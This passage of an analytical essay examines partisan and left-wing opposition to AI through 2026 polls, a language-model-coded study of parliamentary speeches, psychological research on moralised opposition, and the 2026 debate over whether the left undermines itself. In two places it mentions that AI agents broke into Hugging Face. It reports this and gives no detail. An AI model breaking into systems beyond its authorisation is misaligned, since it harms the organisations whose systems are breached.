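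Day also reports that a right-wing consensus is forming against such fears, and that he disagrees with regular contributors to his own magazine and with its executive director. His article counts against the idea that only the left opposes AI, but it also suggests that he and Bannon are in a minority among conservative commentators. Their examples don't show how many Republican voters agree with them.

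## How far the left is more hostile to AI: surveys and parliaments

Steve Bannon and Andrew Day may be unusual among conservative commentators, but until 2025 Republican voters worried about AI more than Democratic voters did. The parties are now almost even on some questions and more than twenty points apart on others, so whether the left looks unusually hostile depends on the question.

### Concern since 2021

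Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52 per cent were more concerned in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 9 per cent were more excited. Nearly all of the rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release, between 2022 (38 per cent) and 2023 (52 per cent). The share was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, so the backlash of 2026 barely shows on this question.

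In 2021, 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and according to Tech Brew (2025) the Republican figure was about 15 points higher. A study by Castelo and Ward that year, cited in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), also linked political conservatism to distrust of AI and reluctance to adopt it. The parties have since converged. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the Democratic figure rose to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025, while the Republican figure fell nine points from its 2023 level to 50 per cent.

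Pew's report on the June 2026 survey breaks down the answers by age but not by party, so the later figures by party come from other polls. In an April Fox News poll, 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, while 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable one. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll with *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 63 per cent of Democrats, 58 per cent of independents and 47 per cent of Republicans thought AI was bad for society.

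Democrats were more hostile than Republicans on both questions. But nearly half of Republicans in the October poll also thought AI was bad for society, and independents were the most hostile group in the Fox poll, with 64 per cent holding an unfavourable view.

### How the question changes the answer

Other polls from 2026 found gaps between the parties of one to 24 points. The gap was one point when University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI was for society. It was 24 points in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports the share of people who call the risks "very serious". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes an AP-NORC survey about the pace of development, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* covers confidence in companies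 and regulators.

| Answer | Source and date of poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, published July 2026 | 85 | 84 | 1 |
| More concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI will affect the US negatively over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41 | 36 | 5 |
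| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65 | 53 | 12 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News, October 2026 | 63 | 47 | 16 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 |

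The measured gap between the parties depends heavily on how a question treats mild worry. The Wisconsin figure includes anyone who thinks AI is at least somewhat risky, which is most people in either party. The YouGov figure includes only the most worried. Together, the figures suggest that the parties differ more in how much they worry than in whether they do.

Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement and offers a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose in 2026. A Democrat who has become much more worried but still likes using a chatbot can keep choosing the middle answer. In the ABC poll, by contrast, almost everyone chose either good or bad.

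Questions about regulating AI also bring in older disagreements about government. In the Annenberg survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by five points on whether AI would harm the country, but by 22 on whether the government had regulated it too little. Intervening events can't explain the larger gap, since people answered both questions in one sitting. A Republican can fear AI and still distrust regulators. Even so, 58 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

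Timing probably matters for some of the other rows, because the parties may really have moved apart since June. The September and October polls came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, while President Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax".

The gap between the parties also varies with the harm. In the summer, 58 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would be bad for the environment. The figures were 66 and 50 per cent for jobs, and 74 and 65 per cent for privacy. A few months earlier, 57 per cent of each party had expected AI to help medical research, so most Democrats see some use for it. In the October poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems and eliminate many jobs. The parties split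 over economic inequality, which 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans called a high risk. Forty per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans said the same of human extinction.

Labow found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement about what the government should do. About as many Republicans as Democrats thought that keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be high priorities, but they disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. The parties' differences on AI seem to come mostly from disagreements they already had.

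### Ideology, age, education and use

Party is only a rough guide to the left, but YouGov (2026) divided respondents by ideology in a March poll for *The Economist*. Liberals were less likely than conservatives to expect positive effects from AI, but more likely to have tried it. Among people who called themselves very liberal, 71 per cent had used AI at some point but only 18 per cent used it regularly, compared with 61 and 28 per cent among the very conservative.

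Most left-wing critics of AI have tried it, contrary to the claim that they never have. The poll doesn't show whether they gave it up on principle or because it didn't help them. A person who last used a chatbot in 2024 would also know little about the models of 2026.

People who use AI regularly have a much better opinion of it. In the same poll, 39 per cent of regular users expected positive effects and 26 per cent expected negative ones. Among those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves, 4 per cent expected positive effects and 62 per cent expected negative ones. In the Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. That 25-point gap is five times the gap between the parties on the same question.

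People who dislike AI also avoid it, so a single survey can't show whether using AI makes people less hostile to it. Use doesn't explain the difference between the parties either. Annenberg found that 20 per cent of Democrats and 19 per cent of Republicans had not used AI in the past month, and that about a third of each party used it heavily.

Young adults have turned against AI most sharply. Pew found that the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026, with 16 points of that rise coming after 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are also the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026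 after improving for two years, and that they worsened most among the young. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, adds that young adults drove a rise in worry about the environment and education. Younger voters lean Democratic, so age probably accounts for some of the party gap.

Question wording also affects how age groups compare. People over 65 are the most concerned group in Pew's series, at 59 per cent, but the least pessimistic in Annenberg's, where 30 per cent expect AI to harm the country. This is probably because so few older people are excited about AI (4 per cent, according to Pew) that even mild concern outweighs their excitement.

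Plenty of the public opposition to AI comes from people with less money and schooling than the magazine essayists, which complicates the picture of AI criticism as a cause of well-off progressives. In YouGov's March poll, 73 per cent of college graduates had used AI, compared with 60 per cent of others. The Fox poll found that 54 per cent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, while 60 per cent of women without a degree viewed it unfavourably.

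### Whether voters followed their leaders

A common explanation for the change since 2023 is that voters followed an elite cue, meaning they based their opinion of AI on the positions of prominent figures they support or oppose. On this account, Democrats turned against AI because Elon Musk and other technology executives allied themselves with Trump in 2024 and 2025, and Republicans warmed to it for the same reason.

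The alliance can explain at most a quarter of the rise in Democrats' concern. Their concern rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025 in Pew's series, and 15 of those points had come by 2023, when Joe Biden was president and Musk had not yet endorsed Trump. The timing fits the nine-point fall among Republicans better, though some of that fall may have happened before the alliance, since Anderson and Bishop compare 2023 directly with 2025.

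Attitudes to the companies fit the expected timing much more closely. In 2024, 59 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 65 per cent for Democrats and 53 per cent for Republicans. The national figure was 59 per cent both times, but the parties had moved in opposite directions, as would be expected if people were responding to a cue from Trump's allies.

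Confidence in regulators changed more, but this is weaker evidence about attitudes to AI, because the presidency changed hands between 2024 and 2026 and people tend to trust a government run by their own side. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats doubted that the US government could regulate AI effectively. In 2026, 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats doubted it. In a spring 2025 survey that Anderson and Bishop also report, 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and only 36 per cent trusted the United States. CBS News likewise found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

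Democrats and Republicans differ more over some technology companies than others. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known brands by reputation, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had quarrelled publicly with the administration over military uses of its models, had a gap of one point and ranked 15th of the 100 brands, against 68th for OpenAI. If Democrats simply disliked AI more than Republicans do, Anthropic should also have had a wide gap.

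The newspaper's claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies is exaggerated. The newspaper also reports that 35 per cent of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans.

Trump's meeting with technology executives on 29 September 2026 gave pollsters a chance to look for a cue at work. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) describes a survey taken in the following week. Among Republicans, favourable views of AI outnumbered unfavourable ones by 15 points, whereas in September they had trailed by one. That looks like a cue, but three details count against it:

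- Republicans had stood at plus 17 the previous December, so they had returned to their usual position, perhaps after a month of frightening news.
- The national figure rose by ten points. Republicans could not have produced that alone unless they made up more than 60 per cent of the sample, so other people must have warmed to AI too.
- Fifty-nine per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the meeting's best-publicised result, an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

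Sampling error is another reason for caution. With 400 Republicans in each survey, for example, chance alone could shift such a score by about 13 points.

Democratic voters had few cues from their own leaders, since most Democrats in Congress had no clear position on AI as late as August. If they took cues from politicians, it was mainly from opponents. They may also have reasoned for themselves, since a voter who thinks Trump is dangerous has a reason to trust a company less once it has allied itself with him. In YouGov's March poll, Democrats said by 64 per cent to 10 that AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while Republicans preferred to let the military decide, by 47 per cent to 24. Either partisanship or a considered view about surveillance and weapons could produce those figures. To tell them apart, researchers would need to show a politician's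 statement about AI to a random selection of respondents and compare their answers with everyone else's.

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada for a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They sorted people into four groups by what they expected AI to do to jobs, prices and product quality, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. Those who saw a threat favoured policies to delay or stop job losses, including bans on some systems, while optimists preferred retraining and help for workers who change industries. These beliefs aligned with existing political preferences. Dolan suggests that voters adopt the views of their chosen leaders, but one survey can't show whether the party or the belief came first.

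### Speeches in 33 parliaments

The best evidence about parties outside the United States comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave*, for which Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include Germany, Brazil, India, Kenya, Japan and the United States.

Most of those speeches have nothing to do with AI. The two political scientists first searched them for words about AI and automation in many languages, which produced 19,411 candidates. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out the 5,317 that connected the technology with work. It labelled each one by diagnosis (threat, opportunity or both) and by up to two responses from a list of four:

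- Regulation and restriction, from workplace safeguards to bans and robot taxes
- Enablement and investment, such as subsidies and computing infrastructure
- Training
- Compensation, which includes unemployment insurance, basic income and shorter working hours

The model saw the speech in its original language but not the speaker's party.

The study used a chatbot to classify speeches about AI and, because this may seem circular, compared its labels with those of human coders. On 538 speeches labelled by the lead coder, the model's labels matched 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. For diagnoses and responses it scored 0.89 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no missed or false labels. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors of this size would obscure small differences between parties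 but could hardly have produced the large ones the study found.

| Party family | What AI means for work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches, an opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat, but less decisively | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement and investment |
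| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and the radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |

The percentages cover speeches with a clear diagnosis, and add up to more than 100 because a speech could contain both. In one of the study's examples, a speaker from Germany's Die Linke called for public rules to protect workers. In another, a speaker from Britain's governing Labour Party acknowledged that AI would displace people but stressed free training.

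The left has no common position in these parliaments. Social democrats, its largest party family, lean towards adoption, and only the radical left consistently combines alarm with a demand for limits. These differences between party families recur across so many countries that Musk's alliance with Trump can't easily explain them, even if it sharpened them in the United States. Radical-right politicians rarely express alarm like Bannon's. They talk about competitiveness and falling behind rather than lost jobs, even though earlier research found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to vote for their parties.

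Compensation accounted for 2.3 per cent of the responses mentioned, against 55.2 per cent for enablement, 21.8 per cent for regulation and 20.6 per cent for training. Shorter working hours came up about 45 times in 1.5 million speeches. The old socialist hope that machines would give everyone more leisure is almost absent from parliamentary debate about AI, even though restriction and compensation are compatible and Sanders's staff proposed both.

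"Regulation and restriction" is a broad label that covers more than opposition to the technology. The biggest topic within it, at 36 per cent, was protection for copyright, creative work and the media. Another 24 per cent concerned rules that speakers presented as compatible with innovation. The category includes calls for film studios to pay for scripts and for employers to explain automated dismissals, as well as calls for a moratorium.

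The comparison between party families also does not account for which parties were in government. In a separate analysis, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more favourable to adoption than opposition parties of the same family. Radical-left parties seldom govern, so some of their hostility may come from being in opposition, though the study found that ideology mattered more.

The collection covers speeches rather than laws, and only speeches about AI and work, so it leaves out much of what people say about data centres, surveillance or extinction. Even in 2026 the subject took up well under one per cent of parliamentary speech, which means few voters can have learned their opinions from these speeches. The collection stops in April 2026, before the agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the Sanders bill, and the parties' positions may have shifted since.

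## Whether the opposition is moralised: the psychological studies

Pollsters count the people who dislike AI but seldom ask what would change their minds. Some psychologists think nothing would change many opponents' minds, because these opponents have come to regard using AI as wrong in itself. In *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), a talk for the academics' association Heterodox Academy, Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto argued that moralising an issue leads people to disregard evidence, pass up benefits and treat a factual question as already decided. He applied this to "a meaningful slice" of the opposition to AI.

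Moralisation turns a preference or practical judgement into a matter of right and wrong. Someone who avoids meat to lower their cholesterol might eat it again on a doctor's advice, but someone who thinks killing animals is wrong would not. A moral objection can still depend on evidence. Someone who thinks AI is wrong because it puts people out of work could change their mind if they learned that it didn't. Psychologists therefore look for a narrower sign of moral conviction called consequence insensitivity, which means saying that one would oppose something however large its benefits or small its harms.

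### A question about genetically modified food

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, applied this test to the technology that campaigners had largely kept out of Europe's fields. In the summer of 2013 they asked 859 Americans to agree or disagree with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The first was "I do not oppose this". The second, and the important one, was "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks ...". The others were that it was equally wrong whatever the amount, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

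Sixty-four per cent opposed genetic engineering, and 71 per cent of those opponents agreed with the second statement. The psychologists called this second group absolutists. Absolutists reported more disgust than others when they imagined someone eating a genetically modified food such as a tomato. They averaged 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters.

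In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues had some participants read ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness in poor countries, before answering. Of those who read the arguments first, 29 per cent were absolutists, compared with 35 per cent of those who answered first. With only 337 usable answers, chance could produce a gap of about ten points, so the pilot can't show whether the arguments had a modest effect.

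The same psychologists later surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found even higher rates of consequence insensitivity among opponents, especially in France (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*). These opponents were also less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it, so their answers do identify people with stronger attitudes, whether or not they meant those answers literally. But such attitudes can change. In a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, the psychologists reported that opponents responded to arguments that addressed their moral objections.

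### Headlines, surveys and a grading task

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and five colleagues, extends this method to AI in four studies. Inbar and Inzlicht both worked on it.

The first study measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralised as those about GM organisms and vaccines. According to a summary reposted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, AI headlines were more moralised than either, and the sharpest rise in moralisation came in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

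Headlines are weak evidence about opponents' motives. A headline about teenagers making fake nude pictures of classmates will contain moral language because somebody has done something wrong, even if the journalist has no objection to AI. News coverage of AI also differs by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to infer the moral of each of 12,924 English-language news stories from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found a cautionary bias in the North American stories.

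The next studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 per cent of participants opposed AI, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said that they would oppose it whatever the consequences, that the amount of use didn't matter, and that it would be wrong even where everyone accepted it.

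The table compares these results with those for GM food. The last column gives the share of all respondents, a figure that critics of the opposition tend to leave out.

| Subject | Source | Opposed (%) | Opponents who were consequence-insensitive (%) | Everyone who was (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, US, 2013 | Scott and colleagues | 64 | 71 | 46 |
| GM food, US | Inbar and colleagues | 65 | 81 | 53 |
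| GM food, Germany | Inbar and colleagues | 83 | 87 | 73 |
| GM food, France | Inbar and colleagues | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| Uses of AI, US | Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues | 6–44 | Most | At most 6–44 |

Absolute opposition to any of these uses of AI was therefore rarer than absolute opposition to GM food. Whether opposition is absolute may also depend on the use. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools disregarded risks and benefits. The same was not true of opponents of the fourth use, apparently chatbots, which are the kind of AI that most people encounter.

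Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues then asked whether people moralise each use of AI separately. They fitted structural equation models, which test whether a few unobserved variables can account for the pattern in people's answers. A model with a single variable fitted best, so someone who moralised AI art was also likely to moralise legal AI. The researchers interpret this as a general moral sentiment about AI. In the reposted summary, Inzlicht treats an opponent's move from one practical reason to another as an expression of feeling.

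The model shows that the answers are correlated, but not why. A general feeling of disgust would produce that pattern, but so would a general reason for objecting to AI. A socialist who objects to AI because a few rich men own it has the same objection to a legal tool as to an image generator. Someone who distrusts every promise the AI companies make would also give similar answers about each product.

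The last study is the most persuasive because it measured what people did. The researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People used AI 42 per cent less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralisation. If an average participant used AI 50 times, someone one standard deviation higher, who moralises AI more than roughly five-sixths of the participants do, would use it 29 times.

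So people's survey answers matched their behaviour, and the attitudes behind those answers lasted. It is less clear whether moral conviction caused the difference. People who moralise AI probably also have less practice with it and less confidence in its accuracy, and either would be a reason to grade without it. An experiment that changed people's moral views and then measured their behaviour would be better evidence.

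### What makes a use of AI acceptable

A Swedish team found that participants distinguished between uses of AI much more than a general moral sentiment might suggest. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with or to AI. Each participant saw 12 and ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each was, from 1 to 7.

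The ratings ranged from 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant to 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Almost everyone thought a romance with a robot was unnatural, while 87 per cent saw a benefit in using AI for tedious tasks.

The researchers tested whether the five descriptions could predict how acceptable people found each use. They left out one use at a time, fitted a statistical model to the other 99, and predicted the missing rating. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in acceptability between uses, compared with 69.6 per cent when the model used only risk and benefit. People seem to weigh practical consequences heavily, but also to care about honesty, accountability and what they regard as natural.

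These percentages describe average ratings, and individuals are much harder to predict. Participants may also have ticked "risky" because they already disliked a use. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by giving equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five descriptions then accounted for 46.6 per cent of the variation, so part of the original result probably came from people making their answers consistent.

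This study and the one on moralisation can both be right, because Eriksson and colleagues compared uses of AI, whereas the single variable in the other study describes differences between people. Most people can agree that drafting emails is a more acceptable use of AI than launching missiles, while some are more hostile than others to both.

The five descriptions cover what people do with AI but not who owns it or who profits from it, which is a large part of the left's case. Researchers could measure how much ownership matters by describing the same legal tool as belonging to either a public library or Elon Musk.

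Eriksson and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it, although the correlation was modest (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In the published version, they call experience a mechanism for changing attitudes. But as with the opinion polls, people who already approved of AI may have been more likely to try it.

Bara (2026), in *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, reports that people became less comfortable with AI art as they learned about the data, training and prompts behind it. This counts against the view that moral objections come from ignorance. It also suggests that information can change people's moral views of AI.

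### Whether the left moralises more

Scott and colleagues found no significant link between political orientation and support for restrictions on GM food once they had allowed for disgust, perceived risk and other differences. They cite other national surveys with similar results. They suspected that people on the left and right valued nature for different reasons. Left-wing people might feel connected to it, while right-wing people might object to scientists "playing God".

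No comparable result links moralised opposition to AI with the left. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that individual differences predicted opposition to particular uses of AI, but its abstract does not list ideology among those differences. Polls find that Democrats are more worried than Republicans on many questions about AI, but a person can be very worried and still be willing to change their mind.

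Other research links liberal politics to dislike of AI without measuring moralisation. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a study that found liberal outlets covered AI more negatively, mainly because of concern that it would worsen social bias. That concern is moral, but it is also about a consequence, and better software could reduce it. PsyPost's *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* describes experiments in which participants considered AI recommendations for films, music and recipes. People are unlikely to reject such recommendations on moral grounds. The researchers examined whether conservatives accepted them more readily because they preferred consistency with their past choices.

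Some left-wing writing fits the charge that opposition to AI is moralised. Gareth Watkins calls AI entirely nihilistic, with no redeeming qualities, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would change that judgement. But the screenwriters bargained over AI and accepted terms that let members use it, and the Sanders moratorium bill lists conditions for ending the halt. People who would oppose AI whatever its consequences have no reason to name such conditions. Even the proposed permanent ban on superintelligence could come from a judgement that the risk is enormous.

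### Whether people mean "no matter what"

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein rejected the original GM finding in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). They pointed out that people who want to ban GM food also think it is dangerous, so answering the question requires them to imagine benefits they don't believe in. They compared it to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because it harms children, so that answer doesn't show indifference to harm.

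Gray and Schein also reanalysed the data and found that, among the supposed absolutists, perceived risk accounted for over 30 times as much of the variation in support for restrictions as disgust did. Perceived risk also predicted support for restrictions slightly better among absolutists than among other opponents, which is the opposite of what the word "absolutist" implies.

This shows that absolutists believe GM food is harmful, but not that they would drop their opposition if they learned it was safe, because people who find something repellent may decide it must be dangerous. Scott and colleagues had raised this possibility, noting that people rely on their feelings to judge risk when they know little about a subject.

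*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies that tested this more directly. Most of the supposed absolutists had misunderstood the survey question or could not give a valid answer. Once the researchers clarified the wording and screened out invalid responders, almost no absolutists remained. Most opponents were willing to welcome GM food in a world where it was safe and useful, when the researchers helped them imagine one.

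Screening out people who refuse to imagine safe GM food may remove the absolutists the researchers are looking for. The true share of absolutists therefore probably lies between almost none and the 71 per cent in the original survey. That range is too wide to support confident claims about what most opponents would do.

This difficulty is likely to be at least as great with AI. In the Eriksson study, people who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). An opponent may therefore find it hard to take a question about great benefits seriously. The question also doesn't specify who would benefit. An illustrator could reasonably answer that no benefit to a film studio would make up for losing their livelihood.

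Participants' written comments are open to the same dispute. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralised AI usually justified their opposition in practical terms. These justifications may have been rationalisations for opposition that would persist whatever the consequences, or they may have been genuine, in which case "no matter what" was an exaggeration. The grading task somewhat supports the view that they were rationalisations, because its benefits were real, but participants may have doubted that AI would grade well or thought the reward too small to matter.

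### Refusals that may be reasonable

Even someone who really means "no matter what" may be right. Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 77 per cent of opponents were absolutists, slightly more than for GM food. Few people would call absolutism about killing dolphins a failure to think clearly, and many would also forbid slavery whatever it did for the economy.

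Absolute rules can also have practical advantages. A defendant might insist that a human judge decide every prison sentence because an exception for accurate software would let officials argue endlessly about how accurate it was. *Moralization* (Zhang, 2025), a review of the research, describes how moralisation helps people regulate their behaviour and pursue goals but can also lead to biased thinking, hostility, polarisation and even collective violence.

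Oldemburgo de Mello took up this objection in August 2026 in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, a reply to people who defend refusing AI on principle. She accepts that such a refusal could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralisation works.

The answer to her question probably depends on the use. The defendant's argument about prison sentences is a good reason to keep AI out of the courtroom, but it doesn't apply to checking spelling. The single underlying variable is therefore awkward for people who refuse AI altogether, since they need a reason that covers every use. An objection to private ownership might cover them all, but someone who holds it should be willing to reconsider a public model such as Apertus.

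Supporters of AI may also moralise it, but these questions would not detect that. Scott and colleagues asked whether people would ban GM food however great its benefits, but not whether they would allow it however great its risks, so a supporter with equally fixed views would have counted only as a supporter. Marc Andreessen's claim that people who delay AI have blood on their hands is as much a moral claim as the left's objections, though it appeals to consequences.

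Critics of moralisation can also take disputed facts for granted. Inzlicht, introducing another essay by his former student, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), wrote that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when someone praises AI, which he called "normal technology". AI's opponents, and many of the people who build it, dispute that description. To find out whether opponents are unusually closed to evidence, researchers would have to ask both sides matching questions, record their politics, and then show each side good evidence against its own view.

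## Whether the opposition defeats itself: the dispute of 2026

People who refuse AI on principle may harm their own cause even if the principle is right. In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans accused the American left of this in an essay for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Left-wing writers replied within days, and the November midterm elections provided some results to compare with the predictions.

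### The comparison with climate denial

Most of Kagan-Kans's evidence is what left-wing intellectuals write and say. He quotes four magazines that describe chatbots as machines for rearranging words. He also quotes Will Menaker, a host of the podcast *Chapo Trap House*, who responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first. He traces this attitude to Emily Bender's "stochastic parrot" argument, which she says holds "in principle", so no improvement in a model's performance could prove it wrong. Kagan-Kans accepts this as a philosophical position but complains that people who hear it thirdhand mistake it for a measurement of what AI can do.

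He compares them with conservatives who used to dismiss climate change. In both cases, he thinks, people treat a description of the mechanism as proof that the effects are small. Carbon dioxide can warm the planet even though it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, because its molecules absorb infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't. "It just predicts the next word" makes AI sound unimpressive because it leaves out what a system has to learn to predict well.

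That is a bad inference in either field, but the situations differed. Climate deniers rejected a consensus that scientists had built over decades. There was no such consensus about AI in February 2026, and many of the people who expected most from it worked for companies that sold it. Kagan-Kans explains that researchers who believed in rapid progress moved to industry, which had the computers, while slow peer review left those who stayed in universities a generation or two of models behind. He suspects that this made industry too optimistic and academia too sceptical. The comparison has become more damaging since September's mathematical results, because anyone who still called AI autocomplete after them was dismissing computer-checked proofs as well as companies' claims about their products.

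He also concedes that left-of-centre politicians took AI more seriously than the intellectuals did. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, told him they did so because constituents kept raising it. Some academic hostility has other causes. A historian who commented on the essay wrote that humanities scholars worry mainly about students who use chatbots before learning to do the work themselves.

### Three ways to lose

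The essay combines three ways in which the left might defeat itself, and they need different evidence.

One argument is that people who think AI is fake will not plan for it. n+1's editors expected the bubble to burst and progress to stall, and anyone who shares that expectation has little reason to draft a treaty on superintelligence or a scheme for displaced workers. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that whoever reaches a big problem first "gets to set all the rules" for debating it. This is a fair criticism of the magazines, but it doesn't explain why Democrats in Congress still had no common policy in August, since by Kagan-Kans's own account the politicians were not the ones dismissing AI.

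Another argument is that people who refuse to use AI give an advantage to opponents who use it. Kagan-Kans cites figures from the American Association of Political Consultants showing that 44 per cent of Republican consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28 per cent of Democratic ones. Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project, worried about the left not using AI in campaigning and policy work while the right did. But the figures show only how often consultants used AI, and using it to write more fundraising emails may not raise more money. They also don't show why Democratic consultants used it less. Among ordinary voters, Democrats and Republicans used AI about equally in the Annenberg survey.

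The last complaint is that the left, by being hostile, gives up the chance to shape AI. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, had already made this complaint from within the left. It compared the present to the drafting of a powerful new country's constitution by "unelected techno-capitalists". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Kagan-Kans that in the left's place he would start by asking how AI could help government deliver public services. Bores wanted to direct the industry's money into the electricity grid, so that new data centres would not depend on old coal plants.

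People hostile to a technology can shape it too, as Hollywood's writers did by striking and towns do by refusing permits. But they can't easily build a better public system from outside, because that takes engineers who want to work on it. The left's online spaces may be driving such people away. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he would post less on Bluesky because the subject was so fraught there, a left-wing journalist replied, "Maybe we can chase him off the goddamn earth too."

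Kayser-Bril doubts there is much in generative AI worth shaping. He writes that left-wing parties could demand public ownership of it, but that the technology may have less in common with nuclear energy than with nuclear waste. He bases this partly on the claim that such systems can't replace people on any meaningful scale, a claim that was easier to defend before 2026.

### Replies from the left

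Brian Merchant's reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, judged the left by its results, citing polls, local victories over data centres, public support for the 2023 strikes, and proposals to regulate AI in New York, Colorado and California. The California proposals included the No Robo Bosses Act, meant to limit managers' use of automated decisions about workers. But the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a version of it in October 2025, so the example also shows that a popular cause can fail to become law.

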